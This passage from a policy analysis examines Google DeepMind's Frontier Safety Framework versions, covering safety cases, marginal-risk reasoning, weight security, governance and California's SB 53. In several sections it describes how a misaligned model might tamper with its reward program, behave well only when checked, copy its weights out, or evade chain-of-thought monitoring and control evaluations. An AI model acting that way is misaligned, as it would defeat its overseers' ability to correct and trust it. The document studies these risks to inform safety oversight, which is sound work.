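|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Releases at deployment level 2, which had no link to particular CCLs | Some protection at level 2, such as monitoring of large-scale use | Safeguards that meet a target based on a safety case |
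| Version 2.0 | General availability releases of models at a misuse CCL | No condition | A safety case that a governance body finds adequate |
| Version 3.0 | All releases of models at a CCL for misuse or machine learning research | Large-scale use of models at a CCL for machine learning research | A safety case that the governance function finds adequate |
| Version 3.1 | All releases of models at a CCL or TCL | High-risk use of models at a CCL or TCL for machine learning research and misalignment | Residual risk that the governance function finds acceptable, with a safety case at a CCL |

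In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set out four levels of deployment mitigations, numbered 0 to 3. Level 0 was the usual safety training and filtering. Level 1 added safeguards against the specific dangerous capability and periodic red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. At level 2, Google DeepMind would use a safety case to set a target for the safeguards' robustness, aiming to keep incidents below a number chosen in advance. It would release the model only after showing that the safeguards met the target. Level 3 was for capabilities that no user should be able to access.

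Google DeepMind did not say which CCLs called for level 2, so nobody outside the company could have named a model that needed to pass this test. In version 2.0, it turned level 2 into a single process for every misuse CCL. Google DeepMind (2025) called the new approach more rigorous. It covered more dangers but no longer set a target in advance. The company now develops the safeguards and the safety case together, revising both as it goes, and the governance body judges the finished argument. Without a standard written down beforehand, it is easier to accept test results that are a little worse than hoped.

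Version 2.0 also defined release narrowly. A footnote defined general availability as public deployment "intended for production use and without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions". A public preview labelled experimental is arguably not intended for production use. On that reading, Google could have opened a model at the cyber CCL to millions of people without an approved safety case.

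Version 3.0 closed this gap. It also extended the approval requirement to large-scale internal use of models at a CCL for machine learning research. One reason, according to Google DeepMind (2025), is that developers are likely to use such models in their own AI development, where a misaligned model could do damage even if it had no outside customers. Internal use of a model that is dangerous only through misuse doesn't need this approval because, as version 3.1 explains, background checks and access restrictions already address misuse by employees.

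Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" internal deployments with "high-risk" ones, meaning uses that could enable a severe threat, such as building Google's security infrastructure or automating AI research. This is a better criterion, because a few AI agents with permission to rewrite security software are more of a worry than ten thousand employees summarising documents. But it is harder to check, because someone at Google has to judge whether a deployment is high-risk, while its size could be checked from usage logs.

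Under the exception for trusted testers, Google can skip the capability assessment, but it must then assume the model has reached a CCL, and it still needs the safety case and approval that follow from that assumption. That safety case would have to rest mostly on who the testers are and what they can do with their access, since Google would not yet know how capable the model was.

The condition is weaker after release. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google "may" update it based on what it learns from monitoring. Material changes go back to the governance function, but Google does not say it would withdraw a model if the revised safety case failed.

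### What a safety case weighs

For misuse, Google DeepMind lists several factors that the assessment "could take into account", so none of them is compulsory. One is how well the safeguards work. Google DeepMind can measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. It needs both measurements because a model that refuses nearly every plain request may still comply when the request is cleverly reworded. In the Gemini 4 Argon report, Google DeepMind therefore evaluates the coverage of its safeguards and their robustness to attack separately.

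The standard for this factor became stricter in version 3.1. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind's example was test results implying that the model posed substantially less risk than it would without mitigations. If safeguards stop 900 of the 1,000 attackers a model would otherwise help, the model fits this example, but 100 attackers still get help. The example in version 3.1 is that attackers are unlikely to be able to get around the safeguards at all.

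Google also considers how likely misuse is and how bad its consequences would be. It takes into account that the model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because someone builds better tools around it, and that someone may disable the safeguards.

The scale of a release matters because even good safeguards sometimes fail. If one attempt in a thousand gets through, a hundred attempts during a private release will probably all fail, while a million attempts during a public release will produce about a thousand successes. Keeping the release small helps less when a single success could be catastrophic, as with some biological threats, because who the users are then matters more than how many there are.

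Google's safeguards have to be stronger if past incidents show that people often try to misuse models at a given CCL, and can be weaker if such attempts are rare. But when the first model reaches a CCL, no model has a track record at that level. Severe attacks are also so rare that a period without one is not reassuring, since an attack with a 10% chance of happening each year will not happen in nine years out of ten. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Attempts are more common than successful attacks, so they are better evidence, but only if Google's monitoring catches them.

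### How much risk is acceptable

The governance function has to decide whether these factors add up to an acceptable level of risk, but Google DeepMind does not define that level with a number, such as a maximum number of incidents, a probability of disaster or an amount of damage. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as acceptable, so this is partly a problem for the whole field. But xAI had published numerical criteria by the end of that year, and Google DeepMind itself had planned in version 1.0 to use a preset number of incidents at level 2.

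The framework implies a benchmark. Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model just below a CCL without requiring the mitigations tied to that CCL. A natural standard would be that a model above the CCL, with its safeguards working, should add no more expected harm than the weaker model does without them. Google DeepMind does not state this rule, and applying it would still require someone to quantify "severe" harm, because the misuse CCLs are defined in those terms.

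Google DeepMind says that mitigations should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This partly means that greater dangers call for stronger safeguards, which few people would dispute. But the mention of innovation implies also weighing what Google and its customers lose when safeguards are strict. For example, a filter that stops most requests for help with cyberattacks but also blocks half of all legitimate security work might count as disproportionate.

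Taken further, balancing risks against benefits would allow Google to accept more risk from a more useful model. If two models were equally likely to help someone shut down a hospital's network, but one also helped thousands of companies repair their software, the governance function could approve that one and refuse the other. Drug regulators do the same when they tolerate worse side effects in a medicine that saves lives. However, this means that the "acceptable" level of risk is not fixed. The most capable models will often have the largest benefits, so the standard may loosen as the dangers grow.

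Version 3.0 introduced its criteria for accepting a risk with the words "for example", so the governance function could also have accepted a risk on grounds that the framework did not mention. Version 3.1 removed those words, but this makes only a modest difference for releases, because both versions separately require approval before release and the list of factors still begins with "such as".

Google DeepMind became slightly less confident about the whole process between versions 3.0 and 3.1. In version 3.0, it said it believed it could "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, but version 3.1 omits the word "reliably".

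### Counting other companies' models

The most debatable factor is what other developers have already released. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind compared its models with other companies' only when recommending levels of security. Since version 3.0, the comparison can also help justify a release. Google DeepMind reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Marginal risk is the harm that occurs with the release minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

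Google DeepMind lists this factor for misuse but not for machine learning research and development, where it considers the model's propensities instead. This makes sense because a Google model inclined to sabotage the company's research is no less dangerous if a competitor's model has the same inclination.

There is a good argument for counting marginal risk when assessing misuse. If anyone could download a model with the same hacking skills as the new Gemini model and strip out its safeguards, holding Gemini back would deprive defenders of a tool for finding and fixing flaws without hindering attackers. A safety case that ignored the other model would count attacks that were going to happen anyway among the harms of Google's release.

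The argument is weaker when the other model has safeguards of its own. In a hypothetical example, a thousand people each try to misuse a rival's model, and 5% of them, or 50 people, succeed. Google is about to release an equally capable model that would let only 4% succeed. The risk added by the release depends on how many successes it would add to those 50.

- If everyone tries both models, and success with one is independent of success with the other, the chance of failing twice is 0.95 × 0.96, or 91.2%. About 88 people succeed, so the release adds 38.
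- If everyone tries both models, but whatever works on Google's also works on the rival's, the same 50 people succeed as before. The release adds none.
- If everyone switches to Google's model and never tries the rival's, only 40 people succeed. The release prevents 10.

Google's safeguards are better than the rival's in all three cases, so their quality alone doesn't determine how many successes the release adds. When people try both models, that number also depends on the overlap, the share of successes against Google's model that would also have been successes against the rival's. With an overlap of *s*, the release adds 40 × (1 − *s*) successes, or 20 if the overlap is 50%. If successes against the two models are independent, the overlap is only 5%. "Likely low" therefore depends on the assumption that the overlap is large.

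It may well be large. The same skilled and patient people will tend to succeed against both models, and a trick that works on one model may work on another. But the two companies train their models differently and fix weaknesses at different times, and someone whose account the rival has closed can open one with Google. The third case, in which the release does good, seems the least likely for determined attackers, who have no reason to stop after failing with one model.

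Google DeepMind describes the comparison in two ways, and the example supports the first better than the second. It calls the added risk "likely low" when other models have "few mitigations". If the rival's model has no working safeguards, every attempt against it succeeds, so the overlap is 100% and Google's release adds no successes. But Google DeepMind's list of factors for the assessment requires only that the other model's mitigations be "less effective" than Google's. If 5% of attempts succeed against the rival's model and 4% against Google's, the rival meets that description, yet Google's release could still add 38 successes. Here Google DeepMind claims only that the release is "less likely to materially increase risk", but this version of the argument still needs the most evidence.

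The comparison also assumes that the two models are equally capable. The list of factors refers to a model at the same capability level, but a CCL is only a minimum. Cyber has only one CCL, so a model that barely reaches it and a model far beyond it are at the same level. If Google's model is the stronger of the two, the people who get past its safeguards can do more damage, and counting how many succeed would not show this.

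The total risk can grow considerably if every company reasons this way. Suppose Google and three more developers each release a model that lets 4% of attempts succeed, and everyone tries all five models independently. Then 193 of the 1,000 people succeed instead of 50, although no single release added more than 38. Google can't cite its own earlier models, because the comparison covers only other companies' models. But its competitors can cite Google's, and Google can cite theirs in the next round. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's view that safeguards protect society only if the whole industry adopts them, since each company's lapse gives the others a reason to relax their own safeguards.

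A comparison with a rival's model can also go out of date. If the rival repairs its safeguards a month later, Google's model may become the easier one to misuse. Google DeepMind does not mention such a change as a reason to revisit a safety case. Comparisons with models whose weights can be downloaded do not go out of date in this way, because the developers cannot take the weights back.

Google could measure the overlap instead of assuming it, though version 3.1 does not require this. Google's testers could run the attacks that get past Gemini's safeguards against the rival's public model. If 36 out of 40 also worked there, the release would add about four successes in the example. If only two did, it would add 38, and the rival's weaker safeguards would give Google little reassurance.

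## What must be in place before development continues

A model that fails the review for release stays inside Google, where its developers can keep training it. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has not required deployment mitigations for "further development". Once a model has reached a CCL, the only condition for training it further is that its weights are secure enough.

It makes sense to let development continue before safeguards against misuse are in place, because customers can't misuse a model they can't reach. Theft, by contrast, is a danger as soon as the model has a dangerous capability. Refusal training is also a form of development, so a rule that stopped all development until the model refused dangerous requests would stop Google from teaching it to refuse them.

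### Harm inside the company

The reasoning is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A misaligned model could sabotage Google's research or security without leaving the company's data centres. Flynn and colleagues acknowledged that large-scale internal use can pose risks, and Google now requires approval for high-risk internal use of models capable enough at AI research or evading oversight.

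Requiring that approval can slow development indirectly, because Google DeepMind counts automating AI research as high-risk use. If the governance function refused to let a Gemini model design and run experiments for its successor, Google's researchers would have to do that work with weaker tools, but they could keep training the current model.

Training carries its own risks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often by running code, and the developer rewards its successes. A capable model might tamper with the program that scores its work, or learn to behave well only when it expects someone to check. The glossary to version 3.1 defines an internal deployment as a release to Google's employees, so a model still in training apparently needs no approval. Security measures help if the model tries to copy its own weights out of Google, a risk Google DeepMind mentions, but they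 don't stop it from learning to deceive its trainers.

A model could also speed up AI progress so much that society cannot adapt, even if nobody steals it and it does exactly what Google wants. Google DeepMind recognised this problem in version 2.0, which says, in the copy held by AGORA, that models able to accelerate or automate AI research "may require measures beyond security and deployment mitigations", and that the company is researching what those might be. Slowing development is an obvious candidate. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 still include only security and deployment mitigations.

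### Three ways to meet the security condition

Under version 3.1, Google can meet the condition for a model at a CCL in any of these ways:

- It brings the security of the weights up to the level recommended for that CCL.
- It judges the security adequate for some other reason, for example because existing measures match or exceed those protecting similar models.
- It judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

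The recommended security level depends on what a thief could do with the model. For CBRN, cyber and manipulation, it was level 2 in version 3.0 and is level 2+ in version 3.1. It is level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, which may include measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights without someone else's involvement. It is level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, which may also include isolating the weights and strengthening data centre security.

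Google DeepMind recommends more security for the research models because a thief could use one to build stronger models with other dangerous capabilities. It recommends no higher than level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's workflows, which makes the weights less valuable on their own.

Google has raised the security level it recommends to 2+, but it can still continue development below that level by using one of the other two routes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher's review, therefore overstates the change when it describes it as a commitment to a higher standard. The levels also leave room for judgement, because Google adopts RAND's security goals but not its list of concrete measures.

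It makes sense for Google DeepMind to compare its security with that of similar models. If a rival's model has the same hacking skills and weaker protection, a thief will probably go after that model instead, and extra security at Google will prevent little harm. But Google DeepMind does not specify which similar models count. If one rival protects its model at level 3, another at level 2 and a third at level 1, Google could match the third and call level 1 adequate. The company would also have to know how well its rivals protect their weights, which is hard to establish from outside.

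Google can also adjust the recommended level based on a similar comparison. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave the example of a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the example has been a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security. The newer example could apply even if criminals had already used one of those public models in a severe attack, on the grounds that protecting Google's model would then make little difference.

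The route through open release is the strangest of the three. The argument that weights don't need guarding if publishing them would do more good than harm works only if Google actually publishes them. Publication gives the model to everyone, including the people who defend hospitals and power grids, while a theft gives it only to the thief and whoever the thief shares it with. A theft may therefore cause the harms of open release without most of the benefits. Google DeepMind's condition does not require publication. Read literally, it would let Google keep a poorly protected model private and go on training it because publishing it would have been worthwhile.

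### What would stop training

Google would fail the condition only if it ruled out all three routes. This would most likely happen if Google were ahead of everyone else. For example, a new Gemini model might be the first anywhere to accelerate AI research substantially, while Google's security is at level 2+ and level 3 is a year away. Google could not point to similar models because there would be none. Publishing the weights would give every competitor and hostile government the same advantage, so Google could hardly claim that the benefits outweighed the risks.

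Even then, Google could judge its security adequate, because matching other companies is only one example of a reason to do so. It might argue that professional testers had repeatedly failed to break in, or that the weights would be of little use without the software around them. Some facts would make this judgement hard to defend, such as a recent theft of another Gemini model or a test in which the testers extracted the weights. But no fact automatically rules it out, because Google fails the condition only if it concludes that its own security is inadequate. Google has not said that it would stop training if it reached that conclusion.

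Google is less likely to fail the condition over a misuse CCL, because Level 2+ is the lowest level it recommends in version 3.1 and it says its overall security may commonly exceed such baselines. Levels 3 and 4 are harder to reach and may soon matter. In its Gemini 4 Argon report, Google DeepMind found that some components of AI research were becoming automated, although humans remained involved.

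The condition becomes easier to meet if security is poor across the industry. A company with weaker security than its rivals fails the comparison, but if they all have weak security, each can cite the others to justify its own.

### When one company is asked to stop

Google DeepMind says that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and that its security recommendations overall will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

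A simple calculation shows how far this is true. In it, four companies, including Google, each have a model that can automate AI research. Each company has a 20% chance of having its model's weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others.

| What the companies do | Chance of at least one theft in the year |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 59% |
| Google cuts its own risk to 5% | 51% |
| Google stops before its model has the capability | 49% |
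| All four cut their risk to 5% | 19% |

Google's extra security lowers the chance of a theft by about 8 percentage points, and stopping lowers it by about 10. If all four companies improve their security, the chance falls by about 40 points. If thieves always choose the easiest target, Google achieves even less by acting alone.

If Google is the only company with such a model, however, better security cuts the chance of a theft from 20% to 5%, and stopping development cuts it to zero. The other companies' weak security doesn't matter yet because they have nothing comparable to steal. The case for waiting for the rest of the field is therefore weakest when Google has a clear lead, but the proviso makes no exception for that situation.

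The proviso can be read as advice to every developer to reach level 4. It can also mean that Google need not reach level 4 until the others do. Version 2.0 supports the second reading, with a remark, since removed, that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend" on other companies. If its rivals stayed at level 2+, Google could match them, judge its security adequate and keep training. Google DeepMind says less about what it would do alone for this CCL than for any other, even though it says that unrestricted access to a model at this CCL "could be catastrophic".

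Apart from the short delay, a serious argument against Google stopping alone is that the company that takes the lead may be less careful. Google would also have less revenue to spend on security and less influence over what other companies do.

This argument doesn't rule out a conditional promise. Google could promise to hold development while its security was below level 4 if certain competitors promised the same. It would lose little if they refused, and no company would have to stop alone if they accepted. When Google DeepMind published version 2.0, it called on developers to work together towards common security standards, but it didn't make this offer then, or in version 3.0 or 3.1. Anthropic and G42 had gone further on their own, saying in the policies that METR quoted that they would pause if their security fell short.

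### When monitoring no longer works

A hold on development seems most natural as a response to misalignment, because a developer may have no safeguard against it. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind set two CCLs for "instrumental reasoning", which here means a model's ability to work out how to pursue a goal, including by evading the people overseeing it.

A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The proposed safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. A model reaches the second level if Google cannot rule out this danger even with monitoring.

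Version 2.0 also explains how a developer would recognise the second level. Google DeepMind proposed that the developer could argue either that the model is incapable of substantially undermining human control or that the monitor would catch it if it tried. To support the argument about the monitor, the developer runs a control evaluation, in which testers check whether the safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. Once neither argument works, the model has reached the second level.

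Google DeepMind offered only "future work" for that situation. Its entry for the second level did not mention a hold, although a general clause in version 2.0 allowed for one at any CCL. Version 3.0 kept the entry but removed the clause. Google DeepMind also labelled the misalignment section "illustrative only" and did not recommend a security level or set conditions for acceptable risk for these levels. A model could have reached the second level without failing any condition for further training, unless it had also reached a CCL in another domain.

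Version 3.1 drops the second level and keeps the first, with almost the same definition, as the "stealth and situational awareness" tracked capability level. Google DeepMind previously listed this ability among those that might lead to severe harm, and now lists it among those that might lead to significant but not severe harm. It reserves the severe category for models that accelerate or automate AI research, where it thinks misalignment could do the most damage. But a model could be very good at evading oversight without being good enough at research to reach those CCLs.

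Unlike the illustrative levels in version 3.0, the tracked level has practical consequences. Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, including from high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it "will" apply more safeguards. However, the GovAI researcher calls the level's definition "notably vague" and points out that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached this level, arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right.

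Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This is reasonable in principle, since a model that could evade oversight but has no propensity to do so is much less of a threat. But the level is defined by stealth, and a stealthy model may be able to hide its propensities from testers.

Version 3.1 lists several safeguards that Google DeepMind may use for models at this level, including monitoring, auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can do. Its example for high-risk internal use is chain-of-thought monitoring, but Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that it did not expect automated monitoring to remain sufficient in the long term. If monitoring failed and the other safeguards could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the governance function should refuse both release and high-risk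 internal use. Google DeepMind could still train the model further and make it more capable, as long as it judged the weights secure enough. Version 3.1 recommends no particular security level for the weights at this threshold.

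## Who decides, and what binds Google to its own text

Google itself decides whether the weights are secure enough, whether a safety case holds up, and whether an alert came too early. How far an outsider can trust these decisions depends on who makes them and what happens if Google ignores its own rules.

### Who approves a plan or a release

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that "we" would formulate a response plan, but did not name who would do so or mention a body that had to approve it.

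Version 2.0 was the most specific. In the copy held by AGORA, response plans go to governance bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. Because of the words "such as" and "and/or", any one of the three councils, or some other body, could approve a plan. But an employee or a journalist could at least ask whether the AGI Safety Council had seen the plan for a particular model.

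In version 3.0, Google DeepMind dropped the names and gave the review of safety cases to "the appropriate governance function". It also dropped the approval of response plans, so since September 2025 the framework has required someone to approve certain deployments but not the plan that follows an alert. This is a loss because the response plan is where Google would most naturally decide to slow down.

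Version 3.1's governance section is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind describes its structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says it has allocated responsibilities across the organisation and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher objects that the section leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

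According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum "which approves model releases". An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, only advises. The Launch Review forum is probably the governance function, or part of it, though the framework doesn't make the connection. A forum that reviews launches also has no obvious role when a model is halfway through training.

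Google may have dropped the names because companies reorganise and a named council can soon be out of date. But it could describe a role instead, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did in giving some decisions to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The current wording, "the appropriate governance function", could mean a panel of safety researchers or the executive in charge of the launch.

### One model under four versions

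Suppose a Gemini model crosses the alert threshold for cyber on 1 March, in the middle of training. The security upgrade and refusal training it needs will take until 1 June. If training continues at the same pace, the model will reach the CCL on 1 May. Google would then have a model with the dangerous capability but without those safeguards for all of May.

| | What Google must do | What Google may do | What an outsider could verify |
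|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | Draw up a response plan and, on the strongest reading, keep the model below the CCL until security is ready | Train until the end of April and run more precise tests | The launch date |
| Version 2.0 | Get the response plan approved, and delay general release of a model at the CCL until a governance body accepts the safety case | Put training on hold, or train through May | The launch date, and the names of councils that might have approved the plan |
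| Version 3.0 | Draw up a response plan, and delay any external release of a model at the CCL until the governance function accepts the safety case | Train through May, if it judges its security adequate | The launch date |
| Version 3.1 | The same, with a finding that the residual risk is acceptable | Train through May, if it judges its security adequate | The launch date, and a summary of the risk assessment that California law requires |

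The versions differ most over what Google can do in May. Under version 1.0, on the strongest reading, Google stops training at the end of April and loses a month. Under version 2.0, it can carry on without meeting any condition. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the security condition applies from 1 May, a month before the upgrade is ready, but Google can meet it without the upgrade by finding that its existing security matches what a rival uses for a similar model.

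Google would not have to tell anyone outside the company about any of this. None of the four versions includes a promise to announce that a model has crossed an alert threshold. Outsiders could not distinguish a month's pause from a month of slow progress, or tell whether Google had skipped a pause or never needed one. Under version 1.0, Google could therefore have broken its firmest commitment without outsiders noticing, and it would have received no credit for keeping it.

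Google publishes a good deal about models it has released. On its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind offers safety reports with the "full results" of its evaluations and its mitigation plans. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing in each misuse domain. These reports help readers judge whether Google was right to release a model, but they are much less useful for judging whether it should have paused in May, because the framework doesn't require Google to publish the date of an alert, the response plan or the state of its security at the time.

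### Telling governments and changing the text

If a model reaches a CCL that poses an unmitigated, material risk, Google DeepMind says only that it "aim[s]" to share information with governments, and only where doing so would make frontier AI safer. The information may include test results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality.

For the imagined model, this could apply in May at the earliest. Even then, Google might reasonably decide that it didn't, since a model that nobody outside the company can use may not pose a material risk to the public unless someone steals it. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said it was "exploring internal policies" for alerting relevant bodies when, for example, a model met its evaluation thresholds, which in this case would have been in March. A government alerted then could still ask Google to wait before the model had the capability, which it has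 by May. Google did not commit to this earlier warning in any later version.

Google can also change the framework at any time. In version 3.0, it said it would update the text at least once a year, and in version 3.1, it said it would review the text at least once a year. The newer wording is weaker but more sensible, since there is no point in changing a document just because a year has passed. Both versions call for an earlier review if Google has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that Google isn't following it.

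Each review includes an assessment of whether Google has kept to the framework. The assessment goes to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google does not promise to publish it, though it would be very useful to outsiders.

The framework requires no notice period for changes and does not keep models already in training under the old rules. If the security condition became inconvenient for the imagined model, Google could publish a version 3.2 on 30 April with a different condition. Google has already removed the hold clause without giving a reason.

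### What California's law adds

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and Google's revenue is well above that. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

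A framework has to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, security, internal governance and the use of outside assessors, but the developer only has to describe its own approach to each. For instance, it must explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it may adopt a lax rule for that review. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California still has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

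Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to meet their legal obligations, according to the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google does not appear to have published one, so it presumably must comply with the Frontier Safety Framework itself.

How much this adds depends on what Google wrote. Here is how the law would apply to the imagined model in three situations, assuming that its cyber risk falls within the law:

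- Google releases the model in May without the governance function's approval. That would violate version 3.1, and therefore the law.
- Google trains the model through May with its old security, having judged that security adequate. That complies with version 3.1, so there is nothing to enforce.
- Google is still using version 2.0 and decides against a hold. That complies too, because the response plan only "may" include one.

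So a duty to follow one's own framework adds little where the framework uses "may" or has no provision. The duty makes Google's condition on release a legal obligation but leaves Google almost as free as before to make decisions about training.

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. If Google's security team found the protection inadequate and the company then announced that it had met the condition, the announcement could violate the law, even though the condition itself is loose. The law therefore discourages Google from misreporting its own findings, but it does not make Google's standard any stricter.

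The assumption about cyber risk matters because the law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than Google's list of dangers. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage, and in which the model played one of a few roles. For cyberattacks, the model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but Google's cyber CCL concerns models that help human attackers. Google could argue that the duty to comply does not apply to much of the cyber section, or to any of the section on manipulation, because the risks they deal with are outside the law. It is unclear whether a court would accept that, since Google publishes the framework as one document.

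#### Disclosure under the law

SB 53 does more for disclosure than for holds on development. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only this last duty could give an outsider regular information about an unreleased model, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

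Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Stealing a model's weights qualifies under the theft heading only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so Google would not have to report a theft under that heading until someone had been hurt. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments narrowed some incident categories to those that actually cause harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

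The law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Google removed the hold clause on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the bill, so it never had to justify that change under the law. It would probably have to justify a similar change now, though the law doesn't define a material modification. But it could still make the change first and explain it afterwards, without anyone's consent. Version 3.1 came out after the law took effect, and its change log gives a reason for only one change, the stronger security level. If a log like that counts as a justification, a company can comply without giving a reason for every change.

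#### Penalties and incentives

The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to the legislature's analysis. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for Google it is a much smaller share. The bad publicity would probably cost more than the fine. Whistleblowers can also sue if the company retaliates against them, which matters because employees are most likely to know about an alert. But an employee who reported that Google had trained the model through May would still have to show that this broke a rule.

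The duty to comply may discourage firm promises. Under SB 53, a company that writes "we will stop training" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may stop training." This makes Google less likely to voluntarily bring back the word "would" from version 1.0, but it doesn't explain why Google removed the hold clause, which was optional and so carried almost no legal risk.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Stricter rules may follow. In September 2026, Moses reports, Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies, and kill switches. Mandatory verification would be a stronger check on the imagined model than the duty to comply is, because an auditor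 would learn of the alert in March.

Google has also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. As written, the code's rule about proceeding only when risks are acceptable is closer to a promise to hold development than anything in version 3.1. The code seems to have influenced how companies write their frameworks. METR (2025) based a sample framework mainly on the code's safety chapter, and the sample covers risk identification, analysis and acceptance much as version 3.1 does. But under the code, the company itself judges whether a risk is acceptable, so the imagined model presents the same difficulty here as under the California law.

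### The criticism and Google's replies

The complaint that the framework commits Google to very little dates back to its first version. In 2024, Stein-Perlman wanted AI companies to make firm commitments, describe what they expected to do, and clearly distinguish the two. He found no firm commitments in version 1.0, only descriptions of what Google expected to do. He also noted that Google DeepMind did not promise to publish test results or announce when a model reached a threshold.

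Two years later, the GovAI researcher is considerably more positive. The *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review calls the new version "a meaningful improvement" and praises the tracked capability levels, the stronger security and the clearer account of the risk process. It also tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to write a separate document for regulators. Besides the thin governance section, its main criticisms concern outside scrutiny. Google may involve external experts "as needed", but does not say when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

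In practice, Google does bring in outsiders. Its *Progress Report* says that it gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from several independent evaluators. That answers part of the criticism, but Google chose to do this and could choose differently for the next model, which is the researcher's point about the framework.

Google's main defence is that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. Google DeepMind writes in version 3.1 that, for this reason, its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and Rohin Shah made a similar point in reply to Stein-Perlman. This is a good reason not to specify a test score at which training must stop, since nobody knows which score corresponds to severe harm. It is a weaker reason for leaving out holds altogether, because Google has more reason to leave a wide margin when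 it cannot measure a danger well, and pausing is one way to do that.

Firm promises can also be mistaken. Google DeepMind's rule about testing at every sixfold increase in effective compute lasted less than nine months. Anthropic promised to define the tests for its next safety level before it built models at the current one, then dropped the promise because it could not reliably predict which capabilities would come next. A company with a bad rule must either follow it anyway or break its word, and if it breaks its word too often, people will stop believing its other promises.

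But Google could adopt something between a rigid rule and "may". It could promise to hold development whenever safeguards are late, unless a named body decides otherwise and publishes its reasons. It would keep its flexibility, and outsiders would know when Google used it. For the imagined model, Google could still train through May, but someone would have to sign a statement explaining why. Attackers might learn from that statement, however, that the weights are poorly protected, and competitors would learn how far the model had got. Google could deal with both problems by publishing the statement after finishing the security upgrade, or by giving it to a regulator in confidence, as it already must with its assessments of internal use.

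Google's other argument, that precautions by one company achieve little, is a reason against a long pause by Google alone when rivals are close behind. It doesn't apply to the complaints about governance and disclosure, because Google could say who can block a deployment without losing anything to its competitors or waiting for the science to mature.

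## What Google did when its models reached the thresholds

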